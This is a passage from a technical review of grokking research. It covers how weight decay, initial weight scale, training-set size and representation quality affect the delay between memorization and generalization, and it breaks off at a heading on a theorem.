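They then kept the two constants fixed and predicted the delay for 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. This was a real prediction, which the norm-separation law lacked, and it used only V_mem from each new run. The average error was 17.7%, while the delays varied by a factor of 41. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 20%, so there was little room to do better.

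The constants carried over less well to other problems. The average error rose to 23.3% when runs with other values of p were included, and for p = 53 it was 67%. V⋆ varied considerably between settings, but the ratio V⋆/V_mem was fairly stable for a given architecture, varying by about 14% for one-layer transformers. If that ratio were exactly constant, its logarithm would be too, and the formula would reduce to a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ). Much of the formula's accuracy may therefore come from the learning rate and the weight decay, with the norm contributing little. The relation to the learning rate was much cleaner than in the norm-separation paper, with the delay scaling as η to the power −1.02. These runs used the whole training set at every step, which removes batch noise.

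The value of κ needs explaining, since 0.25 means that AdamW shrinks the squared norm about four times more slowly than the simple derivation suggests. Truong and colleagues draw on Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi's *Rotational Equilibrium* (2024). Adam's rescaling keeps its steps large even when the gradients are tiny. If those steps point in random directions, they add to the squared norm:

next V = (1 − ηλ)² × V + η²C

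where C is the number of weights. The added term balances the decay at V = ηC/(2λ), so V falls toward this floor and not toward zero. A straight line fitted to ln V flattens as V approaches the floor, and its slope understates the true rate. When Truong and colleagues included a floor in the fit, the estimated rate rose to between 0.31 and 0.86 of 2ηλ, depending on the setting.

The floor may also explain how V_post varies in the norm-separation table. The floor is inversely proportional to λ, so if V_post sits at the floor, V_post × λ should be constant. The product is 291, 284 and 266 at λ = 0.3, 0.5 and 1, but only 194 at λ = 0.1. On this reading, V_post mostly reflects where the optimizer settles, which would explain why it changes with λ while the task stays the same.

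### The weights must also turn

Truong and colleagues also held the norm fixed from the moment of memorization in three runs, and switched off weight decay at that point in three others. None of the six generalized, while all three unmodified runs did. This confirms that weight decay is necessary in this setting.

Truong and colleagues tracked the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorization. In the runs that generalized, the weights had turned by about 47° when test accuracy rose. In the six that didn't, they had turned by only 10° to 13° by the end. Direction changed more slowly than the norm, with a characteristic time of about 4,800 steps against 1,200. They conclude that a network generalizes only if its norm crosses the threshold and its weights also turn far enough, as they had to in the three-weight model.

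A more direct test of the norm multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at memorization, which reduces V by 19%. By the paper's own formula, this should bring generalization forward by about 420 steps. Instead, the median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −353 to +419. The prediction falls just outside that interval, but with only three runs, the result is weak evidence that a smaller norm alone does not bring generalization forward.

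Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested the timing of weight decay in much more detail. In their main task, a network learned to tell whether two whole numbers have the same parity. After the network had memorized its training data, they briefly raised or lowered λ, returned it to its original value, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalized. They varied the size of the change and started it at different times throughout the flat stretch. In total, they ran 239,260 altered copies of 70 original runs across three tasks.

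Under the exponential formula, raising λ by Δλ for τ steps shrinks the norm by an extra factor of e^(−ηΔλτ). This should bring generalization forward by τΔλ/λ steps, regardless of when the increase happens.

The effect of a pulse depended on when it came. In one of Lin and Wang's example runs, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and generalized at around epoch 9,600. Before about epoch 5,000, a stronger pulse could make generalization come earlier or later, with no consistent pattern. After about epoch 5,500, stronger pulses consistently brought generalization earlier, and reductions in λ delayed it. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared. Lin and Wang found the same change on their other two tasks, sparse parity and modular addition.

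They also checked whether a slowly falling norm could explain the change. In 30 runs on the main task, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization for the whole flat stretch, so an exponential decay toward a much smaller critical norm can't describe these runs. Weight decay still controlled the timing in the second half of the stretch, probably by changing the direction of the weights or how the norm was distributed among them. Early pulses could send the network to a solution separated from the original by a region of high test loss, while late pulses changed when the network generalized but left it close to the same solution.

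## Causing grokking on images, text and molecules with larger initial weights

Nearly all the runs described so far trained networks on arithmetic, which networks grok at ordinary initial weights. If a large weight norm causes the delay, then starting with weights that are too large should also produce a delay on other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, and found a delay on all three, though it was usually less dramatic than on arithmetic.

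### The recipe for handwritten digits

On MNIST, a network with ordinary initial weights generalizes as it fits the training data, because even the raw pixels separate the digits fairly well. To delay generalization, Liu and colleagues made two changes they describe as nonstandard. They trained on 1,000 randomly chosen images instead of all 60,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a factor α greater than 1.

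The network had three layers of weights with ReLU activations and was 200 units wide. It was trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 on batches of 200 images. The loss was squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. This is arguably a third nonstandard choice, since most digit classifiers use cross-entropy.

The small training set makes memorization easy. This network has 199,210 weights and biases, and 1,000 images supply only 10,000 target numbers, so there are about 20 parameters for each target. With all 60,000 images, there would be about three targets for each parameter.

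Large initial weights make the network's first fit to the training images generalize poorly. In the runs where Liu and colleagues varied weight decay, they scaled the initial weights by α = 9. Ignoring biases, this multiplies the output of a three-layer ReLU network by 9³ = 729, so an output of 0.1 becomes about 73. The network can correct such outputs on the training images with relatively small changes to its weights, but these changes do little to correct its outputs on images it hasn't seen.

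Squared error forces the correction because it penalizes an output of 73 where the target is 1, even if the predicted class is correct. Training has to bring the outputs on all 1,000 training images down to 0 or 1, but the loss doesn't constrain the outputs on the test images.

The network fitted its training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later, as on arithmetic tasks. The strength of weight decay, λ, controlled the length of this delay. If the critical norm is close to the standard initial norm, the formula for the delay gives about 2,200 steps at λ = 1 and 22,000 steps at λ = 0.1, which is roughly the range where the 1/λ relation held.

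The relation failed on both sides of that range. Stronger decay interfered with the optimization. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be due to implicit regularization, the tendency of the training process itself to lead to certain solutions. If so, weight decay is only one of the factors that can end the delay on MNIST, and the others matter more when it is weak.

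### Maps of norm against dataset size

Liu and colleagues also mapped which combinations of weight norm and training-set size allow a network to generalize. For each combination, they trained with the norm held fixed, as they had for the reduced loss, and recorded the training and test error (one minus the accuracy).

At the standard initial weight norm, training and test error were both low. At a larger norm with the same number of images, training error stayed low but test error rose. A network that groks has to move from this region to one where test error is also low. Training on more images widens the range of norms with low test error, so inducing grokking this way requires a small training set as well as large initial weights.

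On the map of test error, the region below any given error is shaped like a thumb, and its tip marks the smallest number of training images that can reach that error at any weight norm. The time to generalize also rose steeply as the number of images approached a critical size, as Power and colleagues had already found for arithmetic.

### Film reviews and molecules

The film reviews came from the IMDb dataset, which has 50,000 reviews labeled positive or negative. Liu and colleagues kept the 1,000 most frequent words and trained an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. The loss was cross-entropy, so delayed generalization doesn't require squared error.

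With 1,000 reviews, α = 6 and λ = 1, the network fitted its training data by about step 100 but didn't begin to generalize until about step 1,000. This is roughly what the weight-norm explanation would predict. At the learning rate of 0.001, AdamW-style weight decay would shrink the weights to 37% of their size in 1,000 steps, equivalent to reducing α from 6 to 2.2.

The comparison run is less convincing because it differed in two settings. It started at α = 1 and generalized early, but it also had no weight decay. A run with α = 1 and λ = 1 would have isolated the effect of the initial weights. Liu and colleagues also call the signal weak and say the rise was less sharp than on arithmetic or MNIST. Guessing between the two possible answers is right about half the time, which leaves less room for a large jump.

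The molecule experiment used QM9, a database of small molecules and their properties. A graph convolutional network, which passes information between neighboring atoms, had to predict how easily an electric field distorts each molecule's electron cloud. The output is a number, so performance is measured by loss instead of accuracy. With 200 training molecules and α = 3, the test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. This delay did not occur at α = 1.

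Neither of the molecule runs used weight decay, so by the formula the network with large weights should never have generalized. Liu and colleagues infer that implicit regularization must have been present. They could be right, but the inference assumes that the norm has to fall, which is the claim in question. The experiment is good evidence that larger initial weights can delay generalization, but poor evidence that shrinking weights end the delay.

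### MNIST with cross-entropy

A reviewer of *Omnigrok* suspected that squared error was the real cause of grokking on MNIST, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-entropy. On small training sets, the reduced training error was still L-shaped and the test error still U-shaped, but networks generalized over a wider range of weight norms. This is probably because cross-entropy doesn't penalize a large output for the correct digit, so training has less to correct.

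Liu and colleagues had to set α = 100 and use only 200 images, about 20 for each digit, to get delayed generalization. In a three-layer network, α = 100 multiplies the outputs by a million. Test accuracy rose to between 30% and 40% early in training, stayed there for a long time, then climbed to about 75%. Random guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something general well before the late rise. Liu and colleagues still count this as grokking because test accuracy improved after a long plateau, though they concede the curves are less clean than with squared error.

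Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of run in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, using 200 images and initial weights multiplied by 100, with and without weight decay. Without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving, and they traced the failure to rounding errors.

Computers usually store a network's numbers to about seven significant digits, so if the correct logit exceeds all the others by more than about 16, the softmax rounds the correct answer's probability to exactly 1. The loss on that example is then exactly 0, and the gradient on the correct logit vanishes. When the outputs are a million times their usual size, a difference of 0.00002 between two logits becomes 20, so the loss reaches 0 almost immediately. Prieto and colleagues found that the share of training images with zero loss was close to 100% from the start. Without weight decay, it reached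 100% and learning stopped. With weight decay, the weight norm fell, the share dropped, and test accuracy rose again.

This gives weight decay a different purpose than it has in the LU mechanism. The norm has to fall so that the computer can calculate a useful gradient, whether or not the solutions that generalize have a small norm. Prieto and colleagues suggest that rounding may also explain why cross-entropy never produced the full jump from chance to high accuracy that squared error did.

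They also trained networks without regularization while varying a factor that multiplies the logits. A shallow network with squared error generalized at every scale, and the factor changed the length of the delay. Deeper networks, and networks trained with cross-entropy, didn't generalize at any scale, and the factor only changed when they memorized. They conclude that scaling can delay generalization but can't induce it. This is compatible with the weight-norm explanation, which also needs something to bring the norm down afterward. But the limit on depth doesn't hold for every task, since the molecule network had two hidden layers, squared error and no weight decay, and it still generalized late.

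### Large relative to what?

The value of α at which the delay appears depends on the size of the targets as well as on the weights. *Position* (Nam, Lee et al., 2025) explains this with a linear model simple enough to solve exactly. The model multiplies its input by a sum of terms, each the product of two weights, and has to learn to make that sum equal a target number.

Suppose that half the products start positive and half negative, so that they cancel, and that their sizes add up to the target. Training enlarges the positive products and shrinks the negative ones until the sum is right. According to the solution, the positive products must grow by a factor of 2.41, so each weight in them grows by 55%. If all the weights start nine times larger, every product is 81 times larger, and the positive products need to grow by only 1.2% to reach the same target. The weights then change by only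 0.6%.

A network with large initial weights can therefore fit its target while its weights barely change. Dividing the target by 81 instead of enlarging the weights would have the same effect, because only the ratio of initial weights to target matters. Nam and colleagues list larger targets and smaller outputs, alongside smaller initial weights, as ways to remove the delay in grokking. A statement such as "MNIST groks at α = 9" is incomplete without the target values, which were 0 or 1 in this case.

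### Scaled weights on arithmetic

On arithmetic, networks already grok at α = 1, so larger initial weights can only lengthen the delay. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) found that the delay grew almost linearly with α. Their network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and learned addition modulo 53 from half the table, using cross-entropy loss and AdamW at η = 0.0003 and λ = 1.

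The formula depends on the logarithm of the starting norm, so it predicts a curve that flattens. At these settings, raising α from 1 to 2 should add about 2,300 steps, while raising it from 6 to 7 should add only about 500. A nearly straight line means later increases in α add about as many steps as early ones, so the time needed to shrink the weights can't account for the whole delay. Salah and Yevick suggest that large initial weights distort the loss landscape and so slow the optimizer, but they don't test this.

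Another of their results fits the weight-norm explanation better. After generalization, the embedding values clustered around 0.4 and −0.4 regardless of α. The weights started at different scales and ended at about the same one, at least in that layer.

They also enlarged the weights without using α, by drawing them from a range of positive numbers. Weights between 0.4 and 0.8 have a norm about five times that of weights between −0.2 and 0.2, and weights between 1.2 and 1.6 have a norm about 12 times as large. In both cases the network took longer to memorize than with the small weights, but the delay between memorization and generalization was shorter. With weights between 1.6 and 2, test accuracy stayed much lower. However, a smaller shift applied only to the embedding, or only to the other layers, made the delay longer. Still, the delay clearly depends on how the weights are arranged as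 well as on their initial norm.

An earlier experiment separates a large norm from large outputs, though it was designed for another purpose. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 with α = 8 and no weight decay, and held the norm constant. To keep training stable, they set the last layer's initial weights to zero, so the network's initial outputs were zero regardless of the size of its other weights. The network generalized with a shorter delay than one trained at α = 1 with weak weight decay. It failed to generalize when the norm was held at a much smaller or much larger value.

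The best norm in this set-up was well above the standard one, and the norm didn't have to fall. The learning rate was 0.03, 30 times the one Liu and colleagues used, which may be why larger weights worked better. The study is short and exploratory, with a single architecture and five seeds per setting, but it suggests that large initial weights do harm at least partly through their effect on the outputs.

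### The same recipe with other optimizers

If a large α delays generalization only because weight decay needs time to shrink the weights, the weight norm should fall before every late rise in test accuracy. In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) repeated the MNIST experiment at α = 8, training a two-layer network with AdamW, Adam, and the Levenberg–Marquardt method. Levenberg–Marquardt uses the curvature of the loss to make progress at a similar speed in every direction.

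Test accuracy rose late in all three runs, but the weight norm rose, fell or stayed about the same, depending on the optimizer. Grokking therefore did not require a falling norm on the dataset where Liu and colleagues had made their clearest case outside arithmetic.

The length of the delay also depended on the optimizer. The delay was pronounced with AdamW. Levenberg–Marquardt shortened it at every α Jiang and colleagues tried, but with lower final test accuracy. Using Levenberg–Marquardt for the first 2,000 steps and AdamW for the next 20,000 kept the shorter delay and recovered the accuracy. They take this as evidence that during the delay the network stays close to its initial state, learning slowly in some directions, before it begins to change its internal features. Their results are compatible with large initial weights causing the delay, but show that, in this set-up, the delay can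 end without the norm coming back down.

### How artificial is the recipe?

One objection to these experiments is that networks aren't normally trained this way. The MNIST experiment uses less than 2% of the available images, initial weights several times the usual size and a loss that is unusual for the task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that enlarging the weights "seems a bit artificial" and doesn't explain why networks grok arithmetic but not images at ordinary initial weights.

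The loss function, the number of training images and α can partly compensate for one another. The delay still appeared when cross-entropy replaced squared error, but only with one-fifth as many images and an α about ten times as large, and the late rise began from 30–40% accuracy. With enough images, the delay disappears even at a large α. The delay on MNIST therefore needs a fairly extreme set-up, and the closer the loss is to common practice, the more extreme the other two settings have to be.

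An artificial set-up isn't a problem in itself, because testing a cause requires changing it on purpose. The weight-norm explanation correctly predicted the results on three unrelated kinds of data, which is stronger evidence than another correlation between norm and accuracy.

Changing α changes several things at once. At α = 9 the weight norm is nine times as large, but the outputs of the MNIST network are 729 times as large. Adam's steps are about the same size whatever the weights are, so each step is also nine times smaller relative to the weights. Any of these could cause the delay, and the experiments on images, reviews and molecules don't separate them.

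Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, object more specifically that the MNIST effect is spurious, meaning it looks like grokking on arithmetic but arises differently. They split each network into its last layer, which produces the answers, and everything before it, which produces an internal representation of the input. To judge the representation separately, they discarded the last layer and trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, on the representation. They also measured how few dimensions they could randomly project the representation into while a linear classifier could still tell the classes apart. Fewer dimensions mean a better representation.

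On modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, the representation improved gradually from early in training. By the dimension measure, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. On MNIST with large initial weights, the representation got worse throughout the period before generalization, with the probe's accuracy falling and the number of dimensions rising. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, so the network's last layer was overfitting on top of a worsening representation.

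Final test accuracy was only about 80%. Chou and colleagues compare this with nearly 98% for a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier. The comparison may be unfair, because 98% is typical of a support vector machine trained on all 60,000 images. One trained on 1,000 would do worse, but probably still better than 80%.

This is consistent with the claim that a large norm leads a network to a poor first fit, and is arguably a stronger version of it, since the representation gets worse during training. But it weakens the argument from MNIST to arithmetic. If a network's representation gets worse during the delay on MNIST but slowly improves on modular addition, then the same delay in test accuracy comes from two different processes, and a cause found for one need not apply to the other.

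As a control, Chou and colleagues used standard training, with ordinary initial weights and the full training set, and both the delay and the damage disappeared. Because they changed the initial weights and the training set size together, the control doesn't show whether the large weights, the small training set or only the combination caused the damage.

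## Why arithmetic tasks grok at ordinary initialization

Networks grok modular addition even when their initial weights are the standard size, so oversized initial weights can't be the whole cause of grokking. Liu and colleagues argue that the critical norm depends on how the network represents its inputs, so standard initial weights can be about right while the representation is disorganized but much too large once it is well organized.

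### Ordered codes and random codes

Suppose a network adds two numbers in two stages. It first replaces each number with a learned code (its embedding) and adds the two codes. The rest of the network, the decoder, then turns their sum into an answer.

If the code for each number is the number itself, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 both reach the decoder as 7. For the numbers 0 to 9, the decoder then has 19 cases to learn, one per possible total. If the codes are random, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 reach the decoder as unrelated inputs, and it has 55 cases to learn, one for each pair regardless of order. For the numbers 0 to 112, the counts are 225 and 6,441. In general, for p numbers, using the numbers themselves as codes gives about 2p cases, and random codes give about p²/2.

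Learning more cases takes larger weights. Random codes also put inputs with different answers close together, so the decoder's output has to change steeply, which takes larger weights too. Liu and colleagues write the condition as

w_c(bad representation) > w_c(good representation)

The representation also determines whether the network generalizes. With ordered codes, a decoder that has learned 2 + 5 gives the right answer to 3 + 4 without training on it. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) had already traced generalization to such structured representations in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. Using a toy problem later reused in the weight-norm account, they predicted how these representations form and how this depends on training set size.

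### A map of norm and messiness

The toy problem is addition without a modulus. Each input is encoded as a single number, and the decoder has two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. The decoder is trained with squared-error loss to output a fixed random 30-dimensional vector for each sum.

Liu and colleagues describe the codes with one quantity, the representation messiness m:

codes = m × random codes + (1 − m) × ordered codes

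The random codes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The codes go from completely ordered at m = 0 to completely random at m = 1. If the random code for 3 is −0.4, its code at m = 0.5 is 1.3.

They fixed m and the decoder norm w at each combination of values and trained only the direction of the decoder's weights for 10,000 steps. This gives a reduced loss with two coordinates, m and w, instead of one. Here w is the norm of the decoder's weights only, not the codes.

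The resulting map has a region at small w, where the training loss is high and its gradient is strong, and a region at large w, where the training loss is close to zero and almost flat. The boundary between them slants because messier codes need a larger norm to fit the training data. In the flat region, the training loss hardly depends on m, but the test loss depends on it strongly.

The map supports the condition on w_c, but part of the difference in critical norm may come from the size of the codes rather than their order. For the numbers 0 to 9, the ordered codes have a standard deviation of about 2.9, against 1 for the random codes, and larger inputs to a ReLU network have some of the same effect as larger weights. Shrinking the ordered codes to the size of the random ones would show how much of the difference comes from size.

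### Two equations and a path

Training changes both coordinates, and Liu and colleagues describe this with two equations:

dw/dt = −η_D (∂l/∂w + λw)

dm/dt = −η_R ∂l/∂m

Here l is the reduced training loss, η_D is the decoder's learning rate and η_R is the codes' learning rate. Both the gradient and weight decay change the norm. Weight decay doesn't appear in the second equation, so the codes become more ordered only if doing so lowers the training loss.

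In their typical path, a network starts at a point A with messy codes and a norm too small to fit the training data. The gradient there is strong, so the network moves quickly to B, where the loss is low, and momentum may carry it on to C, in the flat region. It has now memorized its training data.

At C both gradients are close to zero, so the codes stop changing. Weight decay shrinks the norm by the same proportion at each step until the network reaches D, near the boundary, where the training loss starts to rise again. Either a larger norm or tidier codes would lower the loss, so the gradient pushes toward both. Weight decay partly cancels the gradient's upward push on the norm, and the network drifts slowly along the boundary toward smaller norms and tidier codes until it reaches the generalizing solution, E.

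Weight decay therefore orders the codes indirectly. It takes away the norm that messy codes need, and the training gradient then orders the codes to keep the loss low.

### Deriving the delay

The delay is the time from C to E. In the flat region the logarithm of the norm, ln w, falls at a constant speed v = ηλ, so the path is easiest to plot with ln w on the horizontal axis and m on the vertical axis. Let L be the horizontal distance from C to E, h the vertical distance, and θ the angle between the boundary and the horizontal axis. Liu and colleagues assume for simplicity that the two learning rates are equal.

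From C to D the network travels a distance of L − h cot θ at speed v. From D to E it travels h/sin θ along the boundary at speed v cos θ, because the gradient cancels the part of the decay that points across the boundary. Adding the two times gives

t = (L − h cot θ)/(ηλ) + h/(ηλ sin θ cos θ) = (L + h tan θ)/(ηλ)

L is the logarithm of the ratio of the norm at C to the norm at E, so L/(ηλ) is the earlier formula for the delay. The extra term, h tan θ, arises because the codes have to be ordered. The delay is still inversely proportional to ηλ, so experiments that vary only the weight decay can't distinguish the two formulas.

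The table uses made-up distances to show the effect of the angle. Every row uses L = 2 (the norm falls by a factor of about 7.4), h = 1, η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The earlier formula would give 2,000 steps in every row.

| Angle θ | Steps from C to D | Steps from D to E | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 270 | 2,310 | 2,580 |
| 45° | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 60° | 1,420 | 2,310 | 3,730 |
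| 80° | 1,820 | 5,850 | 7,670 |

At θ = 90° the boundary is vertical, so messy and ordered codes need the same norm. Shrinking the norm then doesn't push the codes toward order, tan θ is infinite, and the network never generalizes. The explanation therefore works only if messy codes need a larger norm than ordered ones.

### Why more data shortens the delay

Liu and colleagues drew the boundary for training sets of 25, 35, 45 and 55 examples. With 45 or 55 examples, the boundary reached the generalizing solution, and the angle θ was smaller with 55, so the delay was shorter. With 25 or 35 examples, the boundary didn't reach it, so a network drifting along the boundary would end up somewhere else, however long it trained.

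With the numbers 0 to 9, ordered codes give the decoder at most 19 cases, however many examples there are, while random codes give it one case per example. Ordering the codes therefore saves the decoder at least 6 cases with 25 examples and at least 26 with 45. The saving grows with more data, which probably widens the difference between the two critical norms and makes the boundary slant more.

Data also had a strong effect on the delay in later experiments. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using 384 combinations of settings and training fractions from 30% to 97%. Across the 297 runs that generalized, the grokking time was proportional to the training fraction to the power −2.04, so doubling the data cut the time to about a quarter.

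The same fit gave an exponent of −0.64 for weight decay and −0.50 for the learning rate, whereas the formula gives −1 for both. Part of the difference is probably due to the measurements, because Kataria's grokking time includes the time to memorize and the fit leaves out 59 runs that hadn't generalized by step 150,000. Weak weight decay made this failure more likely, so leaving out those runs makes the effect of weight decay look smaller.

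A training set too small for a network to generalize with ordinary training can be enough with distillation, which trains the network to match the output probabilities of another network, the teacher. In *When Data Falls Short*, a transformer trained on 20% of the pairs for addition or subtraction modulo 107 didn't generalize in 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. A student network generalized quickly from the same 20% with distillation from a teacher that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113.

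This doesn't contradict the landscape explanation of the data threshold, because changing the training loss changes the landscape. But these students' norms rose throughout, so they can't have generalized by drifting along a boundary toward smaller norms.

### The same map for handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues made a similar map for MNIST to explain why networks don't grok images at ordinary initialization. At m = 1 the input is the raw image. At m = 0 every pixel is set to the value of the label, so a picture of a 2 becomes a grid of 2s. Values of m in between give a blend of the two.

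On the full set of 60,000 images, the training and test losses behaved alike, and neither depended much on m. For MNIST, raw pixels are already close to the best representation. According to Liu and colleagues, the quality of the representation determines whether test accuracy on MNIST is 95% or 100%, whereas on arithmetic it determines whether the model guesses randomly or reaches 100%.

The comparison would be fairer with fewer images. With only 1,000 images, training and test error diverged at large norms. The agreement between the two losses therefore depends on abundant data as well as good raw inputs. Still, the contrast explains why the scaled-up MNIST networks needed several unusual settings to show a delay in generalization that arithmetic tasks show by default.

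### The rise and fall of the norm

The toy map predicts that the weight norm rises during memorization and falls before generalization. The one-layer transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 followed this pattern, and its norm ended below its initial value. They also report that holding the norm at 0.8 times its initial value almost eliminated the delay in generalization.

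The final drop in norm shows that the generalizing solution has a smaller norm than the standard initial weights, so the initial norm was too large for a good representation. The earlier rise is weaker evidence that messy codes need a large norm. Larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy training loss, so the norm would tend to rise even with well-ordered codes.

Other measurements found the same pattern:

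- In 14 of Kataria's runs that had a clear delay, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization every time, with a median ratio of 0.42. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay alone would take about 870 steps to shrink the norm that far.
- In the norm-separation experiments of Truong and colleagues, the squared norm for p = 113 fell from 3,645 at memorization to 390 after generalization, which corresponds to norms of about 60 and 20.
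- In their study of the grokking timescale, Truong and colleagues saw the norm of a small fully connected network peak at around step 340 in one run and then fall until the network generalized.

The last of these studies also measured something close to messiness. In modular addition the totals wrap around, so ordered codes lie on circles instead of a line, and a few frequencies dominate them. Truong and colleagues found that the codes became more concentrated on a few frequencies while the norm fell. They point out that the timing alone doesn't show that the falling norm orders the codes.

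Kataria also found that the speed at which the norm fell predicted the grokking time, but the norm at memorization did not (rank correlation 0.06). The formula roughly predicts this, since the starting norm enters only through a logarithm and the speed depends on ηλ. But there were only 14 runs, and they also differed in learning rate, weight decay and training fraction, which could easily have hidden a modest effect of the starting norm.

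The norm-separation runs allow a rough check of the counts of cases. Between p = 53 and p = 127, the squared norm after generalization rose from 188 to 428, almost in proportion to p, as one might expect if ordered codes leave the decoder with about p cases. By the same reasoning, the squared norm at memorization should have risen even faster, but it fell from 5,366 to 3,207. The larger problems took about four times as long to memorize, though, so weight decay had longer to act. When the network memorizes, its norm may also be far above the smallest norm that messy codes need.

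The weight norm doesn't always fall when a network generalizes, even on similar tasks. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) compares grokking with what it calls progression, in which the training and test losses fall together while the training loss is still above zero. The norm fell during grokking and rose during progression. The two equations allow for both. If the training loss is still high, its gradient alone can order the codes while increasing the norm.

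### Where the toy model and the transformer disagree

The toy model also predicts that the norm should fall fastest from C to D, where ln w falls at the full speed ηλ. On the boundary, ln w falls at ηλ cos² θ, which is half that speed when θ = 45°, so the fall should slow down before the network generalizes.

In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, the squared norm fell faster as the test loss dropped, between about step 9,400 and step 14,000. They attribute this to weight decay removing the memorized solution once the mechanism for addition is complete, because that mechanism solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does.

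The toy model cannot represent this final stage because it assumes that the decoder is always the best fit for the current codes. Liu and colleagues state this assumption and call the path a "thought experiment". A real network can hold a memorized solution and a general one at the same time, and removing the memorized one can take a while.

Their second, more important assumption is that the codes in the toy model can change only along a straight line from random to ordered, so any pressure to order them leads to the right representation. A real network can change its codes in thousands of directions, and some of these may lower the training loss without helping on unseen pairs. The model shows that shrinking the norm would lead to ordered codes if order were the only way to adapt to a smaller norm, but it doesn't explain why a transformer learns the circles that work for modular addition.

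### How much the norm still explains

In the original account, a network generalizes when its norm reaches a particular value. When the account includes messiness, this critical norm changes as the codes change, so the same norm can be too large for ordered codes and too small for messy ones. This answers part of an objection in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), which calls the mechanism plausible but says that requiring a spherical Goldilocks zone "seems too stringent". It also means that the norm alone isn't enough to predict whether a network is about to generalize.

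The norm still explains why the network leaves the memorized solution once the training gradient has faded, and how quickly it does so, through the factor 1/(ηλ). The representation explains why test accuracy goes from near chance to near 100%, why the amount of data matters, and why images behave differently. The revised account is therefore better described as a theory of how representations form under weight decay than as a theory of weight norm.

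If ordinary initial weights are too large for addition, smaller ones should shorten the delay. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) reports that reducing the initialization scale mitigates grokking when a network learns modular addition as a classification task. But when Truong and colleagues started their networks from a smaller norm and trained them freely with AdamW, the norm climbed back toward its usual value and the networks generalized at about the usual time. The results may differ because strong weight decay soon erases the effect of the starting norm. In networks trained with strong weight decay, the standard initial weights matter much less than the norm that the optimizer and weight decay produce during training.

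## What has been proved about large initial weights and small weight decay

If networks generalize only inside a shell of weight norms, some mechanism must determine the shell's radius and keep it thin. Lyu and colleagues object that neither Fort and Scherlis nor Liu and colleagues say much about why such a thin shell should exist. They add that it is hard to see why the norm should matter at all for ReLU networks.

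### Why a change of norm cannot change accuracy by itself

A network is homogeneous if multiplying every weight by c multiplies its output by c^L, for some constant L. The weights can be written as wu, where w is their norm and u is a direction of length 1, so a homogeneous network's output is w^L f(u; x). The factor w^L doesn't change which logit is largest, so test accuracy depends only on u. A theory that attributes grokking to a falling norm therefore has to explain how the falling norm changes u.

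The argument doesn't cover networks that output numbers, such as the students in Liu and colleagues' teacher-student problem, because shrinking their weights changes their answers.

Lyu and colleagues first checked that the norm matters in practice. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, using plain gradient descent on the full training set (η = 0.002, λ = 0.0001). Training accuracy reached 100% within about a million steps, and test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many. They then multiplied the initial weights by α, setting the second layer to zero so that the network's initial outputs were zero and training stayed stable. The jump in test accuracy came later as α rose from 1 to 100. At these settings, weight decay alone needs about 23 million steps to shrink the weights a hundredfold. Stronger weight decay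 made the jump come earlier, until it was so strong that the network could no longer keep fitting its training data.

### The early phase: a fixed kernel

The explanation that Lyu and colleagues offer starts from what a network does when its weights barely move from their starting point θ₀. A straight-line approximation then describes its output:

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(θ₀; x) lists how strongly the output for input x responds to each weight. These numbers, called the features of x, stay fixed while the network trains, so the network behaves like a linear model that takes the features as its input. Such a model is a kernel method, meaning that its predictions depend on the features only through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Here the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs' features, and it is called the neural tangent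 kernel. A network in this state can fit its training data but can't learn new features, such as the circles that solve modular addition.

Large initial weights keep a network in this state because they magnify small changes, as in Nam and colleagues' linear model. With weight decay the weights shrink a great deal, which seems to rule out the approximation, but the shrinkage changes their length and hardly touches their direction. Write θ̄ for the starting weights before multiplication by α, and δ for how far the weights have departed from that direction, relative to their current size. The weights are then αe^(−λt)(θ̄ + δ), and if the initial output is zero, the scaling rule gives

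f(θ; x) ≈ (αe^(−λt))^L ∇f(θ̄; x) · δ

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With two layers and α = 100, the factor in front is 10,000 at the start, so a δ of about 1/10,000 is enough to give an output of ordinary size. Once the norm has fallen tenfold, the factor is 100, and δ has to be about 1/100. When αe^(−λt) reaches 1, at t = (1/λ) ln α, the weights have to change by about as much as their own size, and the straight-line approximation fails.

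That time agrees with the simple decay formula if the critical norm is the norm at α = 1. The derivation also explains what happens at the critical norm, which the landscape picture does not. At that norm, the network can no longer fit its data unless its weights change direction.

### The theorem

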